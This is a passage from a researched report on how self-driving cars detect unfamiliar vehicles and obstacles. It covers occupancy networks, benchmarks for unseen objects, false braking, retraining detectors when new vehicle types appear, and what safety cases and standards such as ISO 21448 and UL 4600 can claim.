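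Developers can also train occupancy networks without lidar. *LegoOcc++* (2026) describes methods that instead check whether the predicted scene matches what several cameras recorded.

### Grouping points that move together

Something that moves as a unit is probably one object, whatever it's called. Najibi, Ji and colleagues used this idea at Waymo to find moving objects with lidar alone (*Motion Inspired Unsupervised Perception and Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, 2022).

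Their software removes points on the ground and any others that appear stationary, then estimates how far each remaining point moved between two scans. It groups the points once by position and once by motion. It treats points as one object only if they are together in both groupings, which helps separate vehicles driving close together. The software draws a box around each object, facing the direction of travel, and combines views from different moments to estimate the object's full size. These boxes serve as labels for training an ordinary detector with a single class.

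Without any human labels, this detector had an AP of 42.1 for moving objects, at an IoU threshold of 0.4. A detector trained on points grouped by position alone scored 4.7. Najibi and colleagues then simulated unfamiliar road users by withholding the labels for one category and using their automatic labels instead:

| Category without human labels | AP with no labels | AP with automatic labels | AP with human labels |
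|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 0.0 | 65.4 | 97.5 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 0.0 | 20.8 | 88.7 |

The result for vehicles is encouraging because an ordinary detector found none of them. But the 20.8 is a bad sign for e-scooters and cargo tricycles, which are closer in size to a cyclist than to a car.

The experiments also counted an object as moving only if it travelled faster than 1 metre per second. Motion can reveal a delivery robot while it is moving, but not one that has stopped in the road.

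### Judging harm instead of class

Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, propose a detector with just two classes, "harmful" and "harmless". An object is harmful if enough of its base lies inside a danger zone in front of the car. The zone is about as wide as a lane, turns with the steering and gets longer with speed:

depth in metres = 2 × speed in metres per second + a minimum safe distance

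The network receives the camera image, the lidar scan, the speed and the steering angle, but not the zone, so it has to learn the zone's position from labelled examples.

Taha and colleagues trained and tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator. The test included 11 types of object that were missing from the training data, such as a barrel, a hay bale, a shopping bag and a mailbox. These are the AP scores, which depend on the distance between the centres of the predicted and true boxes:

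| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 74.0 | 88.0 |
| Unseen objects, counting every false detection | 65.2 | 34.5 |
| Unseen objects, ignoring detections that match no real object | 71.4 | 72.5 |

The network therefore detected unseen objects in the car's path almost as well as familiar ones, at least in simulation, but none of the 11 was a vehicle.

The definition of harm is also very simple, as Taha and colleagues acknowledge. It depends only on an object's position, not its material or movement. A shopping bag and a steel container count as equally harmful if they lie in the same place, and a child running towards the road counts as harmless until she reaches the zone. The zone's length is also a problem at high speed. At 100 kilometres an hour, it extends 56 metres plus the minimum distance. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes 55 metres, so the minimum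 distance has to cover all the distance the car travels during the reaction time.

Once a detector has located an object, a few lines of code could check whether it overlaps the zone. Locating the object is harder. The two-class labels may help with that, because the network learns from vehicles, pedestrians and static objects together instead of learning each class separately.

### Tests with objects missing from the training data

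In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) made a harder test on real roads. They placed objects such as a chair and a computer monitor on quiet streets, after checking that these kinds of object didn't appear in the training data. STU has 70 recordings with such objects, and the researchers placed the objects in all but two. The scores cover objects within 50 metres that return at least five lidar points.

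Nekrasov and colleagues adapted five existing methods for flagging unfamiliar objects, and all of them did badly. The method that found the most objects, 26 per cent of them, used the network's raw class scores. Judging by its other results, it flagged roughly 90 false objects for every correct one. A method that compared three separately trained networks found only 17 per cent, but with about 12 false objects for every correct one. In one scan, a network labelled a chair "other-vehicle" with high certainty.

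In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report an AP of 61.3 on STU's test set, calculated over individual lidar points, compared with 5.2 for the best of the five earlier methods. They train the network with artificial obstacles. A program takes a patch of road from a recorded scan, raises some of its points into a smooth, random bump and labels the bump as unfamiliar. They also adjust the unfamiliarity score to correct for some classes, such as roads and buildings, having far more points than others.

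This is a big improvement in less than a year, but AP calculated over points doesn't measure how many objects the network found. A large object close to the car can contribute more points than several small ones further away.

TriO also detected several of STU's rare objects, although Sykora and colleagues had not trained it on that dataset. Vision-language methods had trouble with such objects even when the prompt named them exactly. In another dataset, TriO picked out an excavator, fallen traffic cones and an open car door, which an ordinary box around a car can leave out.

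It is still difficult to tell whether an occupied cell belongs to an unfamiliar object. In *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) report that their system scored 65.5 per cent on a measure where random guessing scores 50. However, the planner can avoid an occupied cell without knowing whether the object is familiar.

Most of STU's objects are debris, so the test provides little evidence about how well a system would detect a new kind of vehicle. A vehicle is usually much bigger than a chair, which should make it easier to detect as occupied space.

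### What one trucking company says it uses

*Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026), from the driverless truck operator Aurora, describes a system that combines the two approaches. The main layer identifies and tracks known categories, and a second layer, the Remainder Explainer, analyses sensor returns the main layer can't classify.

The Remainder Explainer determines whether these returns come from a physical obstacle. It then calculates an avoidance score from the object's size, estimated material and motion, so the truck avoids a cinder block but doesn't swerve for a small plastic bag. Aurora says this layer detected a charred trailer partly blocking a truck's lane near El Paso. No such object had appeared in the system's training data, but it gave the trailer a high score and the truck drove around it.

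Aurora chose this example and doesn't say how often the layer misses an obstacle or detects one that isn't there. The Waabi and Waymo papers are research, so they aren't evidence of what those companies' vehicles use on the road.

### A robot, a trailer and a school bus

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 30 kilometres an hour on an American street. A delivery robot is standing at the edge of its lane. Further ahead, a truck pulling a trailer on a thin bar is about to turn right. Beyond the junction, a school bus has stopped with children nearby. The car has an occupancy map with 40-centimetre cells and a velocity for each cell, but no object classes.

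The map is enough to avoid the robot as long as the robot stays still. A robot 60 centimetres wide touches two or three adjacent cells, so the planner avoids a strip 80 to 120 centimetres wide. But the robot's cells have zero velocity, and the robot may start moving again, as the one in Los Angeles did. If it sets off at 1.5 metres per second when the car is 20 metres away, it will have moved 3.6 metres by the time the car arrives, which is enough to cross the lane. The car needs some indication that the object can move by itself, but not its exact class. A record of the robot's earlier movement would also be enough, if the car had detected it arriving.

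The trailer is harder because a bar 10 centimetres thick fills only a small part of a 40-centimetre cell, so the network may predict that the cell is free. Cells of 5 centimetres would show the bar better, but covering the same space would take 512 times as many. The missing bar may not matter while the truck drives straight, because no car would fit into the short gap between the truck and trailer, and both move at the same speed.

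When the truck starts to turn, its cells move right while the trailer's cells are still moving forward. If the planner extends each cell's current motion, it will predict that the trailer will continue straight through the junction. But the trailer will follow the truck and cut the corner, where it could hit a car alongside. Grouping points by motion doesn't solve this, because it would treat the truck and trailer as two objects. The car's software needs to represent the connection between them, but the San Francisco bus collision showed that a prediction based on the connection shouldn't override the motion that the sensors measure.

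Near a school bus, an occupancy map shows where the bus and the visible children are. If it also marks unobserved cells, it shows the area in front of the bus where a child could be hidden. But there are also unobserved cells behind every parked van, and a car that slowed to walking pace for all of them would make very little progress. The car can judge where the danger is greatest if it recognises the school bus and the children.

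An occupancy map can't represent a legal duty to stop. The lane next to a school bus may be free, but the car may still have to stop for the bus's signals. The stop arm appears on the map only as one or two more occupied cells.

### Braking for steam

A system that treats everything solid as an obstacle will sometimes brake for things that aren't solid, such as exhaust and steam. In tests for *All Weather Perception* (2016), lidar returned clear points on cool days from exhaust and steam that people could barely see. One plume at first looked like part of the car that produced it. When the car drove off, the wind blew the plume behind it, and the software grouped the plume's points into one object the size of a person and another the size of a car.

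Lidar also has optical errors. Sykora and colleagues mention blooming, in which a bright reflection appears larger than its source, and pulses that bounce off several surfaces before they return. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers used mirrors to create phantom objects in front of a car running Autoware. In one test, the phantom appeared only when the car was within a few metres, and the planner ordered an emergency stop. This was a deliberate attack, so it isn't evidence of how often phantoms occur in normal traffic. But drivers behind the car can't see a phantom, so they have no reason to expect the car to brake.

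Even a very low error rate causes frequent braking. A lidar that scans ten times a second makes 36,000 scans an hour, so one false obstacle in every 10,000 scans would mean more than three unnecessary stops an hour. The software could wait until an object appears in three scans in a row. This removes errors that last for a single scan, but delays braking by 0.2 seconds, or 2.8 metres at 50 kilometres an hour. A steam plume lasts for seconds, so the car would still brake for it. Waiting much longer is dangerous, as Uber's one-second delay in Tempe showed.

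Some apparent false alarms are real objects. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that many apparent errors in its pictures of STU scenes fall on points that the annotators left unlabelled. Nekrasov and colleagues report that unlabelled points typically include parking meters, utility boxes and lamps, all of which a car should avoid.

Knowing an object's class can help identify false obstacles. Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Condensed Vehicle Gas Exhaust in LiDAR Point Clouds*, look for exhaust where it would emerge from each vehicle, then track where detached clouds are likely to drift. This method wouldn't identify steam from a street vent, because no vehicle produced it. Aurora's software similarly identifies a tumbleweed as soft, so the truck can drive over it if there is no room to change lanes.

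### Do the two layers miss the same things?

A car can combine classed and unclassed detection in several ways. A single network can do both, as in the benchmarks by Tian and colleagues, where every occupied cell has either a known class or the label "general object". Two layers can also process the whole scene separately, with the planner avoiding anything that either one detects. Or the unclassed layer can focus on what the classed layer doesn't account for, as the Remainder Explainer does.

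The leftover approach can miss an object if the classed layer labels it confidently but wrongly. Li and colleagues show an ordinary lidar network that labelled an armchair on the road as road surface. If the unclassed layer examined only unexplained points, it would never receive the armchair. Aurora says its layers work in parallel, so its trucks may not have this weakness.

Avoiding anything that either layer reports is safer, but the car then brakes for the false alarms of both. How much safety it gains depends on whether the layers miss the same objects. If each layer misses a share *p* of obstacles, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, they both miss this share:

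*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If each layer misses 1 obstacle in 100 (*p* = 0.01) and their misses are uncorrelated, 1 obstacle in 10,000 gets past both. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to about 1 in 920.

Some correlation between errors seems likely. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) found that neural networks doing the same task can make correlated errors even if they have different designs and separate training data. Giving the networks different sensor data reduced the correlation more, but still left much of the potential benefit of redundancy unrealised. These sensor experiments used flat views of three-dimensional digits, so the size of the effect could be quite different on a road.

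Classed and unclassed layers perform different tasks. A classed detector may reject a delivery pod because it looks like none of the training vehicles, but an unclassed layer can still measure the pod's height above the ground. If both layers use the same lidar, though, both may miss a black trailer that reflects almost no laser light. They can also share a gap in the training data if the unclassed layer's occupancy labels come from the same annotated boxes as the detector's labels. Training the unclassed layer on geometry and adding radar would make such shared failures less likely.

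A developer can measure the correlation by counting the unusual objects that both layers miss. But if each layer misses 1 in 100 and the misses are independent, both will miss only 1 in 10,000 on average. Confirming such a low rate would take tens of thousands of unusual objects, and STU's 70 recordings contain at most nine each.

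## How is a detector kept current as vehicles change?

A self-driving car can steer around a vehicle its software can't classify, but it still has to predict where that vehicle will go. Developers can improve the prediction by training the detector to recognize the new kind of vehicle, usually through a repeating process called a data flywheel. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps: software flags probable mistakes in recordings from cars in use, annotators correct the labels, and the developer retrains the detector and releases it again. The researchers work for the chip company Qualcomm, so the paper is partly the industry's account of its own methods.

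Suppose a courier company starts using a three-wheeled electric pod with a closed cabin, 2.5 metres long and 1.1 metres wide. It drives in ordinary traffic but sometimes turns onto a cycle path. The detector wasn't trained on anything like it and labels it "car".

### Noticing the pod

The developer first has to find out that the pod exists, and the easiest way is probably to read the local news. Otherwise, the developer has to infer it from unlabeled fleet data. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend watching for falling confidence, changes in the network's features, and inputs that a separate detector marks as unfamiliar. Annotators can later label a sample so that the developer can calculate actual precision and recall.

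To measure drift, a developer can compare the traffic in a reference period with recent traffic. One of the measures that Abbaspour and colleagues list is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ ∑ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ ∑ *q* log(*q*/*m*)

Here *p* is a category's share of the old traffic, *q* is its share of the new traffic, and *m* is the average of the two. The divergence is zero if the shares haven't changed. Suppose 30 per cent of vehicles used to be shorter than 4 metres, 60 per cent were between 4 and 5, and 10 per cent were longer. If the shares are now 25, 60 and 15 per cent, the divergence is 0.0037. But if the only change is that one vehicle in 10,000 is now a pod, the divergence is about 0.00003, roughly a hundredth as large, even if the software puts all the pods in their own category. A single figure for all traffic can therefore show that cars are growing, but probably won't show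 a new type until it's common.

The lengths in this comparison come from the detector, which tends to predict the sizes in its training data, so they may understate the change. Registration or sales figures provide an independent check. If a tenth of the vehicles registered in a city are longer than 5 metres and the detector reports half that share, it may be underestimating the length of long vehicles, or their owners may mostly drive elsewhere. These figures are useless for machines that nobody has to register.

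Broken tracks can also be a clue. The pod covers 2.75 square metres, less than Autoware's default minimum of 3.6 for a car, so the tracker would reject an accurate box. A cluster of broken tracks in one district would be a good reason to look at the recordings. But if the detector draws a car-sized box around the pod, tracking continues normally and doesn't reveal the error.

Several signals fail in this way when the detector is confidently wrong:

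| Signal | If the detector confidently labels the pod "car" |
|---|---|
| Falling confidence | fails |
| Unfamiliarity score | often fails, because the pod resembles a car |
| Disagreement between sensors | works only if another sensor's software gives a different answer |
| Broken tracks | works only if the box or label is unstable or breaks a limit |
| Label compared with movement | works once the pod does something a car wouldn't |
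| Registrations or sales | works if owners have to register pods |
| People checking random vehicles | works, but a sample rarely includes a pod |

The last method is slow. If one vehicle in 10,000 is a pod, a check of 1,000 random vehicles has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one.

Large companies have more data to search, but it is hard to verify how well they search it. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla had collected over 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026, and that Waymo uses a model called a Critic to flag poor driving in more than 100 million autonomous miles. Both claims are second-hand, and neither shows how quickly a company notices a new vehicle. A model that flags poor driving would also miss a pod that the car misidentified but passed smoothly.

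### Finding more recordings

A developer needs many examples of the pod, in different light and from different angles, and tags can help find them. The three-level tagging scheme in *X-World* (2026) has 50 detailed labels for the surroundings, such as weather and road surface, and 21 for the recording car's own behaviour. It focuses on five types of other traffic. These tags would make it easy to find footage of wet roads at night, but they wouldn't make it easy to find pods.

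The selection process that Abbaspour and colleagues describe also compares images with text, so a developer could search for "three-wheeled delivery pod". It can filter recordings by map data, which would help if the pods operate in only one district. But a search can find only recordings the company kept. If the cars upload recordings only when something seems to go wrong, most ordinary encounters with pods will be missing, and the training set will contain mainly difficult ones.

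### Splitting an old class

The developer now has to choose a label. Keeping "car" would be quickest, but the pod can enter a cycle path and a car normally doesn't, so prediction would benefit from a separate class. Adding one means writing a definition for the annotators, setting size limits for the tracker and deciding how the planner should treat the class. If the annotators start before the definition is settled, they may have to redo their work.

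A new class also makes some old labels wrong. If last year's annotators labelled a few early pods "car", the detector will be trained on two different labels for the same kind of vehicle. The developer can relabel the old recordings or record new ones.

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies*, compared these options on the assumption that a label costs the same either way. They justify this by noting that most dataset makers relabel from scratch, to avoid carrying over old errors. One test used wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, first sorted into 123 broad groups and then into 810 species. Another used street scenes from Mapillary Vistas, whose makers had replaced 66 classes with what Lin and colleagues count as 116. In each case, the researchers continued training a network that had already learned the old classes:

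| | iNaturalist, accuracy (%) | Mapillary, mean IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel the old images | 71.26 | 29.05 |
| Label the same number of new images | 73.64 | 30.39 |
| Label new images and also train on the old ones with their old labels | 82.98 | 31.05 |
| Best method | 84.34 | 31.41 |
| New labels on all images, at twice the labelling cost | 84.51 | 31.73 |

Labelling new images worked slightly better than relabelling old ones, but the advantage disappeared when the network was trained from scratch. On iNaturalist, continuing to train on the old images with their outdated labels made a much bigger difference.

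The best method on iNaturalist makes use of old labels, which are usually still true but less specific. Suppose "car" has been split into "passenger car" and "pod". For an object with the old label "car", the network gives probabilities of 0.7 for passenger car, 0.2 for pod and 0.1 for bicycle. Training adds the first two and compares the total, 0.9, with the old label, so the network isn't penalised for choosing either kind of car. The network also generates its own detailed label for the object. Since the old label rules out a bicycle, the software sets that probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.78 and 0.22.

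Adding up probabilities works well if the new class fits inside one old class. It helps less if annotators labelled some pods "car", others "motorcycle" and the rest not at all. Lin and colleagues encountered this problem with Mapillary, whose makers had merged some classes and split others. On that dataset, the method was no better than training on both sets of labels separately.

The comparison also leaves out the cost of finding new images, which could exceed the cost of labelling them when the vehicle is rare. And if the pod first appeared this spring, last year's recordings contain no examples of it to relabel. The choice Lin and colleagues studied is more relevant to splitting a class that was always too broad, such as separating school buses from other buses. They tested image classification and pixel-by-pixel labelling, so the benefit could be larger or smaller for three-dimensional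 boxes.

Muralidhara, Bukhari and colleagues (2024), in *CLEO*, object that Lin and colleagues keep all the old data, which removes the risk that a network will forget what it learned from that data. In their harder version of the problem, the developer no longer has the old data and must preserve the old network's knowledge by training the new network to imitate its predictions. Plain imitation would penalise the new network for predicting "bicycle" where the old one predicted "vehicle", so their method adds the probabilities of the two classes before comparing the predictions. Lin and colleagues' assumption seems more realistic for a car company, because storing recordings usually costs much less than labelling them, though privacy rules could force a company to delete some.

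In *Online Continual Learning with Dynamic Label Hierarchies*, Wang, Twardowski and colleagues (2026) studied a setting where broad and specific labels arrive in any order while the class tree changes. They tested four common methods for reducing forgetting, each combined with stored examples, and none did consistently well on both broad and specific classes. One reason is that a network learns and forgets the two at different rates. The tests used ordinary photographs, but they suggest that a developer should avoid reorganising the class tree every few weeks. A simpler precaution is to store each label with the broader classes above it. *LEVIRDet* (2026), which detects objects in aerial images, trains its network on such labels so that predicting "vehicle" isn't counted as a mistake when the annotation is more specific.

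### Labelling the pod automatically

Drawing three-dimensional boxes by hand is slow, so developers want software to do it. *AutoExpert* (Ma, Hua and Kong, 2025) gave its software written definitions of 18 nuScenes classes and four to eight example images of each. The software finds an object in the camera image and uses a vision-language model to estimate the object's size and orientation. It then moves a box of that size until the box fits the lidar points.

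The software reached an AP of 25.4 across all classes, compared with 12.1 for the best existing method. It did worst where a developer would most need help: even with the most favourable way of combining lidar scans, AP was 13.1 for emergency vehicles and 10.4 for personal mobility devices, compared with 54.1 for traffic cones. It also broke labelling rules, for example by drawing separate boxes around bicycles in a crowded group that annotators were supposed to mark as one.

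*VESPA* (Tempfli, Rivera and Lienkamp, 2025) also combines lidar with vision-language models and uses no human labels. On nuScenes, it reports an AP of 52.95 for finding objects and up to 46.54 for finding and classifying them. AutoExpert has its own test procedure, so these scores don't show which method is better. Both scores are too low for a developer to use the labels unchecked.

Imperfect labels can still be useful for training. In *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform*, Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues (2026) adapted four detectors trained on nuScenes to recordings from a bicycle in Munich. The labels for 941 frames came from voting among several other detectors trained on data from cars, and nobody corrected them. Measured against human labels, these automatic labels had an average precision (AP) of 63.9. Training on them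 raised the four detectors' AP from between 48.4 and 63.5 to between 71.8 and 77.2, so all four became more accurate than the labels they had learned from. This can happen because a network learns what the labels have in common and doesn't copy every random error.

The human labels covered only 86 frames, and the annotator made them by correcting the automatic labels, which may have made the two sets look more alike. More importantly for the pod, the detectors that voted had already been trained to detect all three classes (vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists). If those detectors all label a pod as a car, the error is systematic, and a network trained on their votes will learn it.

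People therefore have to label at least the first pods. They can save time by labelling a pod once and letting a tracker copy the label to neighbouring frames, but checking the copies also takes time. Abbaspour and colleagues say human review of automatic labels is slow because the errors are unpredictable, and they propose using other image models to find likely errors first. Ten labelled scenes were enough to improve a detector's size estimates for familiar cars in a new country, but a new class probably needs more.

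### Learning the pod without forgetting the bus

The quickest way to retrain is to continue training the existing detector on the new recordings. But if only the pods in those recordings are labeled, training treats every car in them as background, and the detector can lose its ability to detect the classes it learned earlier. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting.

Khan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CL3DOD*, measured how severe this is for lidar detectors. They taught a detector the ten nuScenes classes in three stages: cars, trailers and construction vehicles; then buses, trucks and pedestrians; then motorcycles, bicycles, cones and barriers. At each stage, the detector saw labels only for the new classes. These are the AP scores for cars after each stage, and the average for the four classes added last:

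| | Cars, stage 1 | Cars, stage 2 | Cars, stage 3 | Last four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training | 81.6 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 42.4 |
| Old parts of the network frozen | 81.6 | 81.5 | 34.9 | 1.4 |
| CL3DOD | 81.6 | 80.7 | 78.9 | 55.7 |
| Trained on labels for all classes so far | 81.6 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 64.3 |

After continued training, the detector could no longer detect any of the six earlier classes, including buses and trucks. Freezing the old parts of the network preserved its ability to detect cars at first, but then the detector could hardly learn anything new.

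CL3DOD works mainly by restoring missing labels. It keeps a copy of the old detector, runs it on the new scenes and adds its confident detections to the training labels, except those whose IoU with a new human label exceeds 0.7. The full method also trains the new network to imitate the old one's class scores and keeps the new network's predictions stable during training, but restoring labels alone did slightly better after the second nuScenes stage.

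This remedy can mislabel pods. The old detector labels pods "car", so any pod that the annotators missed will enter the training set as a car. Even when the annotators labelled a pod, the old detector's car-sized box may overlap the true box by less than 0.7, and the software then keeps both boxes.

Replay is the more familiar remedy. The developer mixes old labelled examples into the new training data so that the network keeps training on the old classes. When the developer replays all the old examples with full labels, as in the last row of the table, cars score 86.3 instead of zero. It's less clear how few old examples would be enough. According to *Breaking the Model Forgetting Cycle in Long-Incremental 3D Object Detection* (2026), nobody had tried replay from a limited store of examples for this kind of three-dimensional detection before. For camera images, *Incremental Object Detection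 with Prompt based Methods* (2025) recommends pairing replay with a technique that trains a small set of extra inputs, and calls the combination practical.

Replay can also train a detector to ignore newer vehicles. *Replay Consolidation with Label Propagation for Continual Object Detection* (2024) explains that old images lack labels for newer classes, so a pod in a replayed scene may count as background. The paper proposes adding the missing labels to the stored images.

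A company that still has its old recordings can avoid most of this by labelling the pods in all its recordings, old and new, and retraining on the full set. This takes more computing time, but it's the safest choice for a detector that will control a car. Even the small experiment on nuScenes took Khan and colleagues about four days on four processors. They also used the same scenes at every stage and hid some of the labels, while real pods would appear in new recordings, perhaps from a new district or sensor. Neuwirth-Trapp, Bieshaar and colleagues (2025), in *RICO*, warn that such simplified tests can fail to show how well a method would work in practice.

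Prediction software may also need retraining. *Class-Incremental Motion Forecasting* (2026) adds classes to systems that predict movement, and finds that adding them one at a time makes forgetting particularly likely. A developer who adds each new type of machine as soon as it appears would run this risk.

### Testing and release

Before releasing the new detector, the developer has to check that it recognises pods and hasn't become worse at anything else. Either failure can go unnoticed in an average score. On KITTI, Khan and colleagues added vans and trucks to a detector that already recognised cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The version with frozen parts had a higher average score than CL3DOD, 53.0 against 51.0, but it scored zero on trucks and less than half of CL3DOD's score on vans. CL3DOD's score for cars, however, had fallen from 82.6 to 68.5.

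The test also needs enough pods. If the detector finds all 300 pods in a test set, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 1 in 100, provided that the examples are independent, which 300 frames of the same pod are not. Abbaspour and colleagues warn against putting neighbouring video frames, or recordings from the same streets, into both the training and the test data. Such overlap is hard to avoid when only 20 pods exist and they all operate in one district.

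Other parts of the software need testing with the new label, because a tracker without a size limit for "pod" could reject every correct detection. The developer should also repeat old tests unrelated to pods, because an update can introduce faults with familiar vehicles, as Cruise's did with buses. Releasing the update to a few cars first would limit the damage from such a fault but delay the benefit for the rest. Any re-approval by a regulator would add to the delay.

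### Can updates keep up with new vehicles?

An ordinary new car model spreads slowly. European cars last 20 years on average, according to the T&E and Clean Cities figures, so if the number of cars stays constant, owners replace about 5 per cent of them each year. A successful model with 2 per cent of new sales would spread as shown below. The last two columns assume that each self-driving car passes 1,000 cars a day. The size of the larger fleet is NHTSA's estimate for Waymo's fifth-generation system.

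| Time since launch | Share of cars on the road | Seen per day by 3,067 self-driving cars | Seen per day by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 in 12,000 | about 260 | about 1 |
| 1 year | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,100 | 10 |
| 5 years | 1 in 200 | about 15,000 | 50 |

After a month, a large fleet would already have plenty of recordings of the new model, so the main difficulty would be noticing it. A small developer would also have to wait for examples, or buy them from someone else.

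Software can change much faster than this. Cruise updated its cars two days after the bus collision. Waymo started updating its cars nine days after the towed pickup collisions and finished 23 days later. By then, a new model with 2 per cent of sales would still be only about one car in 12,000. But both companies already knew of the problem from a crash, and neither reported adding a class. These dates show how fast a correction can reach a fleet, but not how long it takes to notice, define, label and test a new kind of vehicle.

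The courier's pods could spread much faster than a car model because one company decides where they go. If it puts 200 of them in one district on a Monday, a self-driving car there may meet several that morning. A legal change, like Germany's e-scooter ordinance, can be even more sudden because it can apply to machines already on the road.

Legislators usually publish a new rule before it takes effect, which gives developers time to prepare, but a courier company may introduce pods without announcing them. If the pods arrive before the update is ready and someone notices them, the developer can temporarily remove the district from the cars' operational design domain.

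## What can a safety case claim about vehicles that do not exist yet?

A company that wants to remove the human driver from its cars has to argue that they will be safe enough without one. Engineers call this argument and its evidence a safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) quotes the definition in UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles. The definition requires a convincing argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The evidence describes vehicles that were on the road when the company collected it, but the cars will also have to drive among new kinds of vehicles that appear later.

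A safety case usually divides its overall argument into smaller claims. One might be that the system detects all vehicles in its operating area, which depends on several assumptions.

### What the plain claim assumes

Suppose the developer cites a test in which the detector found all 100,000 labelled vehicles. The developer first has to assume that the annotators and the readers of the claim mean the same thing by "vehicle", because a missed cargo tricycle doesn't count against the detector if nobody labelled it.

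The recordings also have to represent the traffic in the operating area. If the recording cars drove only on weekdays, the test may contain hardly any of the caravans and boat trailers that people tow at weekends. The mix of vehicles has to stay the same after the test too, and a courier company's new pods would be enough to change it.

The word "detects" needs a definition too, since detecting a vehicle five metres away is no use to a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. The claim also leaves out the detected vehicle's size, class and movement, so a car could satisfy it and still hit a vehicle it had detected.

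*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) lists 14 reasons why a fault-free neural network might still misread the road. Three come from the open world and closely match the assumptions above. Developers can't fully specify an operational design domain (ODD), because the combinations of roads, objects, surfaces and lighting are practically endless. Any finite dataset leaves part of the ODD uncovered. The world also changes, but developers train the network as if it didn't.

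Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch give the e-scooter as an example of a road user nobody foresaw. Their rare cases also include "a strange and rare form of car", so an object can be unfamiliar even if its class is familiar.

Abrecht and colleagues suggest recording in varied conditions on real roads, not on a test track or in simulation, so that the data contain details nobody thought to specify. Developers can also use lists of unusual cases to set coverage targets, test important groups separately, and monitor cars in use for unfamiliar input, then add what they find to the specification. These measures are sensible, but the paper concentrates on describing the problems and doesn't quantify how much any measure reduces the risk. It also points out that a developer can't control a change in the surroundings, because it happens outside the technical system. A courier's decision to buy pods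 is such a change, whereas an ageing camera is part of the system and the company can replace it.

### Why can an ODD exclude snow but not new cars?

A developer can exclude some difficult conditions from the ODD. For example, a robotaxi company can exclude snow by checking the forecast and keeping its cars in the depot. Snow is easy to recognise, and the company loses only a few days of business while it waits for the roads to clear.

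In principle, a company could exclude new vehicles in the same way. The engineering association SAE's definition of an ODD allows for the "presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics" (quoted by Abrecht and colleagues). A company could therefore write that its cars operate only among vehicle models launched before 2026.

To follow this rule, a car would have to detect that a vehicle is new, but a detector that labels a pod "car" with high confidence gives no warning. Koopman and Widen describe this as a general problem with driverless cars. Without a driver, the car has to enforce the limits of its ODD, but a machine-learning system has difficulty recognising a relevant feature that its training didn't cover. For example, a network trained on few examples of people in yellow clothing might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person.

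Even a self-driving car that recognised every new model couldn't avoid them all. In the previous section's example, a model with 2 per cent of new sales makes up one car in 1,000 after a year. To avoid that model alone, a self-driving car that passes 1,000 cars a day would have to pull over about once a day. Stopping can also be dangerous. Robotaxis that stopped when they were unsure have obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco.

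Excluding unfamiliar vehicles is more realistic where somebody controls the entrance. For instance, the operator of an automated car park could turn away any vehicle that isn't on an approved list. On a public street, the self-driving car company can only stop driving there, and it has to find out about the new vehicles first.

### What do the standards cover?

Several industry standards deal with parts of this problem. The table applies them to the three-wheeled courier pod from the previous section:

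| Standard | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | harm from malfunctions | a software bug deletes the pod from the object list |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | harm from incomplete requirements or technical limits, with nothing broken | the detector has no class for pods and labels one "car" |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | safety of AI components | the training set contains no pods |
| UL 4600 | the safety case for the whole vehicle | the company has no way to find out about pods after release |

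ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen observe that the standard implicitly assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design. That assumption is reasonable for brakes, which engineers can specify in detail, but a detector that ignores unlabelled pods may be doing exactly what its training data specify.

ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), describes how a weakness in the system, such as having no class for pods, can lead to a hazard. A triggering condition, here a pod on the road, exposes the weakness and causes a wrong output, the label "car". The self-driving car may then do something dangerous, such as turning across a cycle path because it expects the pod to stay in the traffic lane.

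A wrong output can also be harmless. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, a network mistakes an unfamiliar sign for a different one, but both signs require drivers to stop.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers reduce the risk from known hazards by improving the design, and search for unknown hazards through testing. According to Abrecht and colleagues, clause 11 requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and clause 13 requires them to monitor the system in use for new risks. Both clauses apply to future vehicles, but monitoring matters more because testing on the road cannot reveal how the system handles a type of vehicle that nobody has built yet.

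In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which is less formal than a full standard. It extends this work to AI components and the data used to train and test them. Abrecht and colleagues, who wrote before its publication, report that the idea of listing safety concerns helped inspire it.

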